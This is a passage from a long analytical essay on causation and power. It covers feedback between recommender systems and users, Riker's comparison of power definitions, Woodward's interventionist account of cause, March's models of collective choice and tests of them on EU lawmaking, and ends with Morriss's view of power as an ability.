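Mehta and colleagues note that they measured whether one message helps predict another, which doesn't prove that it causes the other. A hidden cause, such as a sleepless night, could make a user send delusional messages for hours, and some of its effect would look like influence between the messages. The sample also contains no comparable users who talked to chatbots at length and came to no harm, so it can't be used to estimate how common these loops are.

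### What does a short trial miss?

Many trials of AI persuasion cover a single conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it, and talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. They sent four or five messages on average, then rated their belief again. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is an effect of what the model argued.

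Even this effect depends on how researchers measure belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the change in earlier trials of AI dialogues came from asking people to explain their evidence before their first rating. The statement they rated often included that evidence, so a lower rating might mean they had given up a reason but kept the belief.

A one-round trial can show how people respond to a particular system while the system stays the same. On the video platform, raising the prediction at random for some users would show that each extra minute predicted adds half a minute of viewing. The trial would miss the effects of retraining, any influence that participants had on people outside the trial, and any effects of repeated exposure. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people answered "more sad" only 50.7% of the time in their first block with the network, so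 a trial that stopped there would have found almost no effect.

Running the trial for longer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that the platform introduces autoplay in region A but not in region B, and that the regions have equally many users. After many rounds of retraining, average daily viewing settles at these levels:

| | Region A | Region B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoplay | 20 | 20 | 0 |
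| Autoplay in A, one shared model | 21.5 | 20.5 | 1 |
| Autoplay in A, a separate model for each region | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Autoplay in both | 22 | 22 | 0 |

If a platform tests autoplay in region A but not in region B, and trains one model on data from both, autoplay in A also raises viewing in B. The difference in viewing between the regions then stays at 1 unit however long the trial runs, although introducing autoplay everywhere would add 2. To measure the long-run effect by comparing the regions, the platform has to keep their models and training data separate.

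Logs can cover months of ordinary use and show when people's behaviour changed. They are much more useful if they also record which version of the system each person used and which data went into the next version. Even then, logs alone can't rule out hidden causes, a problem the study of delusions also had.

Staggered deployment, in which a developer switches regions to a new version on randomly chosen dates, lets researchers compare regions that have switched with those that have not. A change that follows the switch in each region is harder to attribute to an election or a school holiday. The comparison ends when the last region switches, so effects that take longer to appear remain uncertain. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run long randomised studies, and that outsiders could use browser extensions to alter a chatbot's replies.

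Developers don't need to experiment on anyone to test how users influence a model in turn. They can train two copies of the model, one on data from people who used the old version and one on data from people who didn't, and compare the results. Glickman and Sharot did something similar when they trained their network on different sets of labels.

### Who influences whom?

Once we date each step, Simon's procedure gives a causal order again, as it did in Wold's version of the office. This month's recommendations come before this month's viewing, which comes before next month's model. Each party influences the other by a definite amount. An extra minute in the prediction adds half a minute of viewing this month, and an extra minute of average viewing adds a minute to next month's prediction.

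We cannot use the order of events to divide the long-run result between the recommendations and people's own interest in cookery. Of the 20 minutes people watch, 10 would disappear if the recommendations stopped affecting them. But all 20 would eventually disappear if people lost their own interest, because the predictions would also fall towards zero. The two effects add up to 30 minutes, so we cannot treat them as shares of the 20.

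*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it. Once viewing has settled at 20 minutes, retraining the model again changes nothing, but without recommendations people would watch half as much. Someone who saw only that viewing had stopped changing might wrongly conclude that the platform no longer influenced anyone.

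Two parties can influence each other without being equally powerful. If one of a million users watches for an extra minute, the average rises by a millionth of a minute, and so does the next prediction. The platform can change the recommendations for all million users at once. It can also change the feedback loop, by choosing which behaviour to train on or by no longer retraining. If it froze its prediction at 20 minutes, autoplay would add one minute to people's viewing in the long run instead of two.

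## Do rival definitions of power rest on rival ideas of cause?

A committee member can affect what the committee decides without affecting how anyone else votes. Simon's formula, "A's behaviour causes B's behaviour", does not obviously count this as power, because she affects a decision rather than another person's behaviour. In 1964 Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found that some concerned effects on people and others effects on outcomes. He argued that this disagreement came from a deeper one about what a cause is.

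### Five definitions

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik wanted to know how voting rules divide power among the members of a committee or legislature. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, offered an index that we can calculate from the rules alone. Imagine the members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the pivot is the member whose vote first gives the coalition enough votes to win. A member's power is the share of orders in which she is the pivot:

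$$P_i = \frac{m(i)}{n!}$$

Here *m*(*i*) is the number of orders in which member *i* is the pivot, and *n*! is the number of orders in which *n* members can join. If three members have one vote each and decide by majority rule, the second to join is always the pivot. Each member comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a power of 1/3. Riker supposed that being the pivot is attractive because the last member needed can dictate how the winners share the gains.

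March compared roles by how far each could narrow the range of outcomes. In an article of 1957, he proposed that

$$R_1 \text{ has at least as much influence as } R_2 \iff m(Q_{1k}) \le m(Q_{2k})$$

where *Q*<sub>1k</sub> is the set of outcomes that remain possible once role 1 chooses behaviour *k*, *Q*<sub>2k</sub> is the same for role 2, and *m* is some measure of the size of a set. Suppose that a director and her deputy each approve or reject a project, and that their choices together fix its budget:

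| | Deputy approves | Deputy rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Director approves** | 100 | 50 |
| **Director rejects** | 0 | 0 |

If the director rejects the project, the only possible budget is 0. If the deputy rejects it, the budget could be 50 or 0. So the director has more influence when the behaviour is rejection. When the behaviour is approval, each leaves two possible budgets, so their influence is equal if *m* counts possible budgets. But if *m* measures the gap between the largest and smallest budget, the director has more influence here too, because her approval leaves a gap of 50 and the deputy's leaves a gap of 100. The ranking can therefore depend on which measure we choose.

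The other three definitions apply to two people at a time. Dahl measured how much A's act changes the probability of B's response. In 1959 the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright (not the philosopher Nancy Cartwright) held that one person's act creates a force in another to comply and a force to resist. The strength of the act is the first force minus the second, and one person's power over another is the strength of his strongest possible act at the time. In 1962 the sociologist Georg Karlsson used rewards to define *i*'s power over *j*. It is the difference between the most and the least satisfaction that *i* can leave *j* with, when *j* responds in the way that is best for himself and nobody else interferes. If a manager can leave a subordinate with any level of satisfaction from 2 to 10, his power over her is 8.

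Riker thought that Dahl's and Cartwright's definitions would agree if someone could translate Cartwright's forces into probabilities. Even then, at least four separate meanings of power would remain, and he doubted that a more general definition could combine them. Power as Karlsson defines it may rise while power as March defines it falls. If one member of a group gains the ability to punish the rest, they may unite against her, leaving her with less control over what the group does.

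### Can power disappear?

Riker illustrated the difference with a group of three people who have equal chances of influencing an outcome and no chance of influencing one another. A secret ballot comes close to this. Each person has a power of 1/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index, and all three have equal influence on March's measure. But on Dahl's, Cartwright's and Karlsson's measures, each person's power over each of the others is zero.

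He concluded that power over outcomes always exists, because something will happen and somebody will have a hand in it, while power over people can vanish altogether. (Negative power doesn't count as vanishing. In Dahl's example of the contrary son, the father could perhaps get the lawn mown by asking the boy to go swimming.)

This conclusion partly reflects how Shapley and Shubik built their index. Every order has exactly one pivot, so the members' shares always add up to one. The index therefore measures how the rules divide the committee's power, but not how much power the committee has. If the company's board began to ignore the committee's votes, each of the three members would still score 1/3.

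The zeros on Karlsson's measure are also doubtful. In Riker's statement of that definition, *j*'s satisfaction depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on what everyone does. Suppose *b*'s satisfaction will be 10 if a motion passes and 0 if it fails. If *b* votes for it and *c* votes against, *a*'s vote decides the outcome, so *a*'s power over *b* is 10 even though *a* and *b* can't affect each other's votes. It would be zero only if *b* didn't care which outcome *a* chose. So power over outcomes usually brings some power over the people who care about them.

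### Recipes and complete conditions

Riker traced the definitions that concern people to an idea of cause from the philosopher Douglas Gasking. In his 1955 article "Causation and Recipes", Gasking proposed that we say "A causes B" when we could produce an event like A as a means of producing one like B, which makes A a recipe cause of B. Strandin (2020) explains in *Taking Control* that Gasking wanted to show why causation has a direction even when cause and effect happen together. When iron glows with heat, for example, the heat and the glow are simultaneous. We have a general technique for making things hot, putting them on a fire, but none for making things glow, so we say that the heat causes the glow. Gasking thought that people who had a general way of making things glow, and who could heat iron only by using it, would say that the glow causes the heat.

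Riker admired this as an account of ordinary speech but thought it unfit for science, for two reasons. Scientists apply the word "cause" to events nobody can manipulate. A recipe also takes for granted everything except the ingredient the cook changes. If we say that a monopolist raised the price by restricting supply, we assume that demand stayed constant, though it could also have moved the price. He made the same complaint about Simon's wheat example, because it does not include demand as a variable.

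He preferred to say that A causes B when B occurs if and only if A has occurred. A cause is then a necessary and sufficient condition, and a full statement of it lists all the antecedents that the effect requires and no others. A recipe is about how somebody could bring the effect about, so an effect that nobody can bring about may have no cause. Necessary and sufficient conditions explain why the effect happened, and on this definition there is always a cause, even if nobody has identified it.

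Riker concluded that power over people goes with recipe causes, and power over outcomes with necessary and sufficient conditions. He found the match clearest for Karlsson and for Shapley and Shubik. He thought March's definition was ambiguous because March began with a recipe for influencing people but moved towards explaining outcomes. Dahl wanted anyone who used his measure to describe the source, means and range of the power as well, and Riker took this as another attempt at a complete explanation.

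His first impulse was to banish the concept of power, but he expected little sympathy from his colleagues, so he proposed instead that everyone who defines power should at least say what theory of cause the definition reflects. He also wanted the usual definition to move towards outcomes, like the Shapley–Shubik index, but to apply beyond committees. In his view, scholars could keep studying how a president can control Congress, as long as they warned readers not to expect a complete explanation.

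The match between power and cause is weaker than Riker suggests. The answer to "How can the chair get this motion passed?" is a recipe, but for an outcome. The answer to "Why did this senator vote against the bill?" explains one person's behaviour, and a good answer might list every condition that mattered. So whether a definition of power concerns people or outcomes does not settle whether it relies on recipes or complete conditions. Riker also treats the definitions that fit badly as attempts at a complete explanation, so it is hard to see which definition he would have accepted as a counterexample.

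### The committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes

In an addendum, Riker tried to measure power using only necessary conditions. In his example, member *a* has 50 votes, *b* has 49 and *c* has 1, so a majority requires 51. Together *b* and *c* have only 50, so no coalition can win without *a*. Riker counted *a* as necessary in six cases out of six, and *b* and *c* in four each. Dividing by the total of 14 gives them shares of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

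His six cases appear to be the six orders in which the members can join:

| Order of joining | Members present when the coalition first wins | Pivot | Members it needs in order to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* | *b* | *a*, *b* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *a*, *c* | *c* | *a*, *c* |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | *a*, *b* | *a* | *a*, *b* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *a*, *c* | *a* | *a*, *c* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* | *a* |
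| *c*, *b*, *a* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* | *a* |

The third column confirms the Shapley–Shubik figures, since *a* is the pivot four times and *b* and *c* once each. But Riker's total of 14 matches a count of every member present, whether or not the coalition needs them. In the last two orders, the coalition would still have a majority if either *b* or *c* left. Counting only the members it needs gives *a*, *b* and *c* totals of 6, 2 and 2, or shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

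Riker also described a necessary member as one who belongs to a *minimal* winning coalition, one that would lose if any member left. The coalition of all three is not minimal, so the last two orders drop out. The counts become 4, 2 and 2, and the shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both corrected counts match existing measures of voting power. For this committee, the Penrose–Banzhaf index, scaled so that the shares add up to one, gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the Deegan–Packel index gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Voting Power*, a survey of such indices, covers both.

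The error does not affect Riker's immediate point that counting necessary members gives different shares from counting pivots. But it makes his wider proposal less attractive. He hoped that necessary and sufficient conditions would make power unambiguous, but even in a committee of three, "necessary" has at least two reasonable readings with different results.

Riker then showed that, in this example, his measure becomes the Shapley–Shubik index if we count only the cases in which a member is the pivot, as if members valued winning only when they cast the deciding vote. He concluded that the index, his best example of power over outcomes, contained a recipe-like idea of cause after all.

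### Interventions with a stated background

Later theories of cause keep Gasking's link with manipulation but drop several features that Riker disliked. The philosopher James Woodward, who developed one of these theories, surveys them in *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his theory and Judea Pearl's, an intervention is a change with certain causal features, whoever or whatever produces it. The moon can therefore cause the tides even though nobody can move it.

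Gasking's own answer was that melting polar ice could count as the cause of a rise in sea level in a past geological age because people can produce events of the same sort on a smaller scale. But it is hard to say what makes two events the same sort without mentioning causes. Strandin also finds a worse problem in Gasking's conditions, which require a general technique for producing a cause and rule one out for an effect, so nothing can be both. A chain of command would then be impossible, because a colonel's order could not both result from a general's order and cause the troops to march.

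Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention. Suppose head office wants to find out whether a manager's overtime requests affect his subordinate's hours, so it sends him a letter fixing how much overtime he requests. The letter alone must now determine his request. It must not affect her hours in any other way, as it would if it also threatened redundancies. Head office must not have been prompted to write by something that affects her hours independently of the request, such as a backlog. And the letter must leave the other causes of her hours as they were. Ordinary manipulation can fail these tests. A doctor who gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own may still make them feel better because they expect it to work.

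All four conditions mention causes, so this theory, like Simon's, can't reduce causation to anything else. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we can check the conditions without already knowing whether the request affects her hours. Strandin argues that the theory is still too circular to define causation, but accepts that it helps explain how people learn about causes from experiments.

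Woodward defines a causal effect as a difference between two interventions against the same background:

$$\text{effect} = Y_{\text{do}(x),\,B} - Y_{\text{do}(x'),\,B}$$

Here do(*x*) means that an intervention sets the cause to *x*, and *B* describes the other causes of *Y*. This answers much of Riker's complaint about demand. In the version of the wheat model used earlier, the price is *p* = 8 − 0.1*c*, where *c* is the crop. The numbers 8 and 0.1 describe what buyers will pay, so the model already includes demand, but as a constant. If half the rain fails, the crop drops from 30 to 15 and the price rises from 5 dollars to 6.50.

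Suppose buyers also become willing to pay 2 dollars more at every size of crop. The price then rises to 8.50, and a model that omits this change predicts the wrong price. But it still gives the correct effect of the drought, which adds 1.50 whether or not demand has risen.

Other changes in demand do alter that effect. If buyers can no longer switch to rye, the price equation might become *p* = 11 − 0.2*c*. A crop of 30 still sells at 5 dollars, but the same drought now raises the price to 8. An economist who reported only that drought raises the price by 1.50 would mislead people in such a year. The economist can avoid this by stating the background or adding a variable for it, without listing every condition for the price. Pearl's equations include a term for all the causes that the model leaves out, so they are not meant to list every cause.

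One equation is also enough to answer both of the questions that Riker assigned to different ideas of cause. In the first overtime example, the subordinate works five hours in a backlog week when the manager requests four. Pearl's definition of a causal effect gives the result under the intervention, which is all five hours. Woodward's gives the two hours that the request adds compared with requesting nothing, which is what a manager looking for a recipe wants to know. The equation also accounts for the other three hours, which are due to the backlog.

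The equation also does not have to be a law that holds everywhere. Woodward argues that a generalisation can explain if it would still hold under interventions, and that some laws do not explain. The equation can explain this week's overtime even if the subordinate changes her habits next year.

We can restate all five definitions of power in these terms:

| Definition | Act that changes | Effect to observe | Everyone else |
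|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | One member's vote | The committee's decision | Those ahead of her in the order vote yes, the rest no |
| March | One role's choice | The range of outcomes left | May choose anything |
| Dahl | A's act | The probability of B's response | Does not change |
| Cartwright | The strongest act available | The net force on the other person | Does not appear |
| Karlsson | Any act available | The other person's satisfaction | Does not interfere |

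To explain the first row, suppose that in any given order, everyone ahead of a member votes yes and everyone behind her votes no. She is the pivot exactly when changing her own vote would change the result. The Shapley–Shubik index is therefore the share of orders in which an intervention on her vote makes a difference. This means the index is based entirely on recipes, though Riker saw only a trace of them in it.

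The definitions differ over which effect counts as power and what to assume about other people, but they can share one idea of cause. Authors would help readers more by stating those two choices than by following Riker's advice to name a theory of causation. The index does not solve the separate problem of how to divide credit for the result of a single vote when no one person's vote made the difference.

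Part of Riker's worry remains, because somebody still has to choose the background. Kowalenko argues in *Manipulationism, Ceteris Paribus Laws, and the Bugbear of Background Knowledge* that Woodward restricts explanation to changes that are serious possibilities, and that we need background knowledge to judge which changes those are. For example, a political scientist who thinks the deputy could never defy the director will not examine what would happen if he did.

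The background conditions may also include the people whose power matters most. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a blog post, describes a woman called Samantha in a deeply racist society. Her genes give her dark skin, other people therefore deny her an education, and she can't read. In that society, intervening on her genes would change whether she learns to read, so her genes count as a cause of her illiteracy. But this conclusion assumes that the people who keep her out of school would still treat dark-skinned people the same way. To find their power over her, we have to ask what would happen if they let her in.

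## Why did March conclude that power explains little about collective choices?

In 1955, James March hoped that a theory of influence would help researchers study many kinds of decisions. In his 1966 chapter "The Power of Power", published in David Easton's *Varieties of Political Theory*, he asked when the concept of power helps to predict what groups choose, and concluded that it helps in far fewer cases than he had once thought.

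The chapter treats power as an intervening variable, something we infer from one set of events and use to predict another. Teachers treat ability this way when they infer it from one examination and use it to predict results on the next. Similarly, if a committee member has won most of her past arguments, we may infer that she is powerful and predict that she will win the next one. This works only if her power stays much the same from one decision to the next or changes in ways we can predict.

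### Counting wins

March's 1955 article describes a simple way to measure influence between two people, which the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck had used with married couples. The two people answer a series of questions, each with two possible answers, and then have to agree on a joint answer wherever they differed. The index is the share of these disagreements that the more successful partner wins. If a wife wins 12 out of 20, it is 60%. March thought this reasonably straightforward so long as every question counts equally. But the index ignores how much each question matters, so a husband who wins 19 arguments about films and loses the only one about where to live would score 95%.

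Even in 1955, March doubted that a single number could describe influence, writing in a footnote that a one-dimensional index would "rarely be of much utility". He also thought it might be necessary to distinguish influence over which alternatives people consider from influence over which one they choose. For example, a chair who draws up a shortlist and leaves before the group chooses has only the first kind of influence.

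Sometimes we can compare influence without a common unit. If A still decides alone everything A used to, and now decides other matters alone too, we can say that A's influence has grown. But if A has gained control of the holidays and lost control of the car, we can't use this test to tell whether A's influence has grown or shrunk.

March added that his approach did not commit anyone to a "Newtonian psychology". Yet four of the six families of models he examined in 1966 treat power much as physicists treat force.

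### Six kinds of model

| Family | What determines the group's choice | What we should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Luck, perhaps within limits set by where people start | Past winners do no better than anyone else next time |
| Basic force | Everyone's position, weighted by a fixed amount of power that everyone uses in full | The same weights fit one decision after another |
| Force activation | The same, except that people may use only part of their power | A person's weight varies with how hard she tries |
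| Force conditioning | Power that grows with success | Early winners go on winning |
| Force depletion | Power that shrinks with use | People who have recently exerted themselves do worse |
| Process | The steps by which people trade, solve problems or pass on information | The outcome depends on those steps and on what is at issue |

A chance model gives us a baseline for judging the others. Suppose that 1,024 people each have ten disputes and settle every one by tossing a coin. On average, 56 of them will win at least eight. An observer might well take these people for the local elite and look for what they have in common. But in their next ten disputes, they will each win only five on average.

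Strodtbeck's index has the same weakness. If a couple settles ten disagreements by tossing a coin, the more successful partner will win about 62% of them on average. A record of wins is therefore evidence of power only if the same people keep winning.

### A weighted average

Under a basic force model, the outcome *y* is an average of the participants' positions, weighted by their power:

$$y = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

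where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the position of participant *i* and *p*<sub>i</sub> is that participant's power. Suppose that three members of a committee want a budget of 0, 50 and 100, and that their power is 5, 3 and 2. The budget will be

$$y = \frac{5(0) + 3(50) + 2(100)}{5 + 3 + 2} = \frac{350}{10} = 35$$

We could infer these weights from past decisions. Suppose we know that the committee settled on 35 when the members wanted 0, 50 and 100, and on 50 when the first member wanted 100 and the other two wanted 0. If the model is right, the first member must have 50% of the power, the second 30% and the third 20%. We can then predict that if they want 20, 80 and 60, the budget will be 46. If the committee settles on 75 instead, the model is wrong.

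So the basic force model can fail, and March thought that it usually did, because powerful people do not use all their power on every decision. According to *Interpersonal Power*, research has consistently confirmed that people leave some of their power unused. A force activation model allows for this by multiplying each person's power by the fraction *a*<sub>i</sub> that she uses:

$$y = \frac{\sum_i a_i p_i x_i}{\sum_i a_i p_i}$$

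If the first member uses only a fifth of her power and the others use all of theirs, the weights become 1, 3 and 2, and the budget rises from 35 to 350/6, or about 58.

This model is more realistic, but it is nearly useless for prediction if we can't observe how much power people use. The committee's positions and power are the same in every row of this table:

| Budget | First member uses | Second member uses | Third member uses |
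|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All her power | 5/12 | None |
| 35 | All her power | All | All |
| 58 | 1/5 | All | All |
| 90 | None | 1/6 | All |

Any budget between 0 and 100 fits some combination of fractions. The model would rule out a budget of 120, but so would almost any model in which the members compromise.

We could also change the power figures without worsening the fit. If all three members had a power of 10 and used 50%, 30% and 20% of it, the budget would again be 35. Only the product of power and use affects the outcome, so we cannot work out from the outcome how much of the product is power. Observing more decisions does not help, because each one adds three unknown fractions. This is another failure of identification, and it means a researcher who expected the first member to win can always explain her defeat afterwards by saying that she didn't really try.

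The remedy is to find out how hard people will try without looking at who won. *Interpersonal Power* offers some help. The theories it covers generally predict that people are more likely to use power when more is at stake, when using it has fewer drawbacks for them, when others are likelier to comply and when they have fewer other ways to get what they want. The evidence supports these predictions, though most of it comes from relations that people enter voluntarily. If we knew in advance that the budget hardly mattered to the first member, we might predict that she would use a fifth of her power and that the committee would settle on 58. This prediction could be wrong, so the model would now be testable.

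### Power that changes with use

A reputation for winning may help people to win. Under a force conditioning model, two colleagues, Ann and Ben, might begin as equals and become steadily less equal. Suppose Ann's chance of winning the next dispute is

$$\frac{\text{Ann's wins so far} + 1}{\text{disputes so far} + 2}$$

She has an even chance of winning the first dispute. If she wins it, her chance in the second is 2/3, and if she wins that too, her chance in the third is 3/4. In about 18% of such pairs, one colleague will win all of the first ten disputes. If a coin toss settled each dispute, this would happen in 0.2% of pairs.

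But fixed differences in power can produce the same records. Suppose instead that success has no effect, so Ann's chance of winning is the same in every dispute, and that across many such pairs this chance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Mathematicians have proved that this model and the first, known as Pólya's urn, give the same probability to every sequence of wins and losses. Even with records of wins for thousands of pairs, we therefore couldn't tell whether winning had made Ann more powerful or her power had been fixed all along.

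An experimenter could test whether success increases power by rigging the first dispute in Ann's favour. Her chance of winning the second would rise to 2/3 if success increases power, but remain 1/2 on average if it does not.

Using power can also reduce it. A senator who has called in most of her favours to pass one bill has fewer left for the next, and she may have made enemies who will retaliate. Suppose the first member of the committee has used four of her five units of power in a quarrel elsewhere. If she uses her remaining unit, the budget is 58, the same as when she had all five units and used a fifth of them.

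The conditioning and depletion models make opposite predictions about someone who has just won a hard fight. Each prediction can be tested on its own, but a researcher who chooses between the models only after seeing what happens next can attribute a second victory to that person's reputation or a defeat to their exhaustion.

### Choices without a power index

March's last family, process models, describes how a group reaches its decision. For example, members may exchange favours, pool what they know or learn of a proposal from one another. Suppose a committee must choose among three bridge designs, and all its members want the cheapest one that is safe and legal. The engineer knows that the cheapest design will not stand on the local soil, and the lawyer knows that the next cheapest would break planning law, so the committee chooses the third.

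We could have predicted this if we had known what each member knew and that the committee drops any design that someone has a sound objection to. The next month, the same committee chooses an insurance policy, and a fact that only the accountant knows settles the matter. An observer who measures power by these results will give the engineer and lawyer high scores for the first month and the accountant a high score for the second. Neither set of scores predicts the third month's decision, but the process model still can if we find out who knows something relevant.

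The engineer influenced the choice of bridge, since the committee would have chosen the cheapest design if she had missed the meeting. On Simon's definition, her knowledge gave her power that month. But we worked out her influence from the process model, so the word "power" adds nothing to the prediction.

March's verdict was roughly that a stable index of power usually contributes little to predicting complex collective choices. He did not deny that people influence one another, and he accepted that experimenters can vary power in a laboratory and that it explains choices in some groups. *Interpersonal Power* overstates his view when it reports that he found the concept superfluous, because in the chapter it summarizes, March asked under what circumstances power "does, or can, contribute" to prediction.

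The encyclopedia article better supports a narrower criticism, that Simon, Dahl and March himself in 1955 had treated several processes as one. Researchers have found that power based on rewards and punishments depends on being able to see whether people comply, while power based on expertise or legitimacy does not. If a manager goes on holiday, a subordinate who works late because she fears him may go home on time, while a colleague who works late because he trusts the manager's judgment about the backlog will probably stay. Even if we had measured the manager's power over the two as equal last month, we couldn't use that measurement to predict what both will do this month.

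One could measure each kind of power separately for each kind of issue, much as Dahl had confined his measure to a particular act and response. But a committee of ten has nine relative weights to estimate for each kind of issue, or 45 for five kinds. Few committees make enough comparable decisions to estimate that many weights and then test them on new cases.

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, cites March's chapter as an early expression of disappointment. He suggests that mainstream political scientists mostly stopped trying to improve their definitions of power in the following decade. He agrees that researchers who want only causal explanations have no use for a meaningful concept of power. March was asking only about prediction, but Parietti concludes that students of politics should want more than causal explanations.

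### Forecasting laws in the European Union

A fair test of March's doubts would measure positions, power and effort separately from the outcome, and compare a weighted average with other models on the same decisions. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, a comment on an early round of tests that used European Union decisions, calls such comparisons "exceptionally rare in political science". The fullest version of those tests appeared in 2006 in *The European Union Decides*, where Thomson, Stokman and colleagues applied a range of models to one set of proposals from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws.

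The data covered 66 proposals and 162 contested issues. Experts placed the member states, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue. They also estimated how much the issue mattered to each of them, which political scientists call its salience. The "compromise model" then predicted the outcome as

$$y = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i p_i s_i}$$

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is salience. This is a force activation model in which an expert's estimate replaces the unknown fraction. The power weights can come from the voting rules, for example from the Shapley–Shubik index. Salience ratings are not perfect evidence of effort, since an expert who already knows who won may overestimate how much the winner cared. But the researcher can no longer adjust them freely to fit the result.

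The main rivals were procedural models, which use the rules about who may propose, amend or block a law to predict what each participant would do at each step. In *Evaluating political decision-making models*, Achen (2009) judged the forecasts. The compromise model did well in these comparisons, and the procedural models generally did worse.

That ranking has held up fairly well in a different setting. In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, Franchino and Mariotto (2022) tested models on reforms between 1997 and 2013, when failure to agree would have been damaging. They confirmed that the compromise model was accurate and robust. A procedural model also did well once they included the damage from failure, so earlier researchers may have underrated such models by misjudging that damage. But the procedural model was more sensitive to errors in the data.

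Other results are less favourable to simple averaging. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tested a model in which players make proposals and threats and revise their beliefs about one another as they go. It outperformed its competitors in most tests on EU data, and by a wider margin where politics was closer to the competitive, potentially coercive kind his theory describes. His model describes a process, but his forecasts have generally also required estimates of each player's potential influence, so a process model may still use a power index.

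After the EU had grown to 27 members, Thomson returned to the comparison in *Resolving controversy in the European Union* to find out whether enlargement had changed how members settled their disagreements.

### Did the power weights help?

A compromise model includes positions and salience as well as power, so its accuracy alone does not show that power explains outcomes. To isolate power's contribution, we have to compare forecasts with and without it. When political scientists compared several bargaining models on 66 EU decisions, one that included salience did best. Models based on bargaining resources were less accurate on average, although their point predictions were relatively precise. Governments' domestic constraints were not a particularly important resource.

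This is some support for March. Knowing how much each government cared seems to have helped more than knowing how strong it was. However, weak results for power weights don't prove that power is unimportant, as we can see by comparing the weighted average with the ordinary one. In the basic force model,

$$\text{weighted average} - \text{ordinary average} = \frac{\text{Cov}(p, x)}{\bar{p}}$$

where the covariance is taken across the participants, and *p̄* is their average power. In the committee, the most powerful member wants the smallest budget. The covariance is −50 and the average power is 10/3, so the weights lower the prediction by 15, from 50 to 35. If large countries are as likely as small ones to be at either end of the scale, the covariance will be close to zero on most issues. Power weights will then barely change the forecasts even if votes matter a great deal. A better test would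 concentrate on issues where the strong and the weak disagree.

Errors about positions can also hide the effect of power. Suppose the first committee member wants a budget of 20, but the researcher has recorded 0. The model then predicts 35, when the correct position would give 45. Reducing her power from 5 to about 2.8, with her position still recorded as 0, would also raise the prediction to 45. Junge and Koenig (2007) urge researchers on EU lawmaking to specify more carefully what the participants want.

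### Why might averages predict well?

A weighted average can predict a decision even when nothing like a contest of forces produces it. One alternative is a bargaining model in which everybody loses if talks fail. Suppose that each member's loss from an agreement is the square of its distance from her preferred budget, and that her loss from no agreement is *K*. In a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model in game theory, the members choose the *y* that maximises

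$$\prod_i \left(K - (y - x_i)^2\right)^{w_i}$$

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is each member's share of bargaining strength. Each bracket is what she gains by agreeing. When *K* is very large, the logarithm of the product is approximately a constant minus

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i w_i (y - x_i)^2$$

and the value of *y* that makes this sum smallest is the weighted average of the positions. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the committee, the budget is about 35.4 if *K* is 100,000. If *K* is only 10,000, it rises to about 39, because the member who wants 100 now has less to lose from a breakdown and can hold out for more. This may be part of the reason why the compromise model did so well on the reforms that Franchino and Mariotto studied, where failure was costly.

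Even interpreting this model's weights as something like power can be wrong when governments exchange concessions. Suppose France and Germany have equal power and disagree about fishing and car exhausts. France wants 0 on both issues and Germany wants 100 on both. France's salience ratings are 90 for fishing and 10 for exhausts, and Germany's are the reverse. The compromise model predicts 10 on fishing and 90 on exhausts. If each government simply gives way on the issue it cares less about, the outcomes are 0 and 100. The model would look very accurate, although the governments did not compromise on either issue.

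Trading of this kind does seem to happen in the EU. In a study of 28 Commission proposals, participants often shifted their positions during negotiations, and compromise and exchange explained these shifts best. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* also raises the question of whether negotiators treat each issue separately or as part of a series. If they treat it as part of a series, a government that seems weak on one law may be giving way in return for support on a later one.

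We could tell the two explanations apart by changing the procedure. Suppose the two issues are now settled separately, by different ministers who can't make deals across them, and that France and Germany split the difference whenever they can't trade. If exchange produced the earlier results, both outcomes should move to 50. If salience determines how much of its power each government uses, the outcomes should stay at 10 and 90.

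## Can an ability such as power explain what happens?

March asked how well power predicts what groups choose. The political theorist Peter Morriss raised a more basic doubt in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (second edition, 2002). He argued that power is an ability, and that an ability cannot explain the events in which somebody uses it. He also thought that people's abilities have too little in common for a general theory of power. This second argument does not depend on the first and has lasted better.

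### Opium and broken glass

An ability is a kind of disposition, a property we describe by saying what would happen in certain conditions. Salt is soluble, meaning it would dissolve if somebody put it in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "power", "ability", "capacity" and "tendency" among the names philosophers have used for dispositions. A manager can have power over a subordinate without ever using it, just as salt can be soluble without ever touching water.

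Morriss objects that we identify a disposition by its possible effects, so mentioning the disposition cannot explain them. In the stock example, if we say that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", we can predict what will happen to the next person who takes it, but we have not said what about opium makes people sleepy. Similarly, if we say that a woman stayed late because her manager has power over her hours, we seem to be saying only that she is someone who stays late when he asks.

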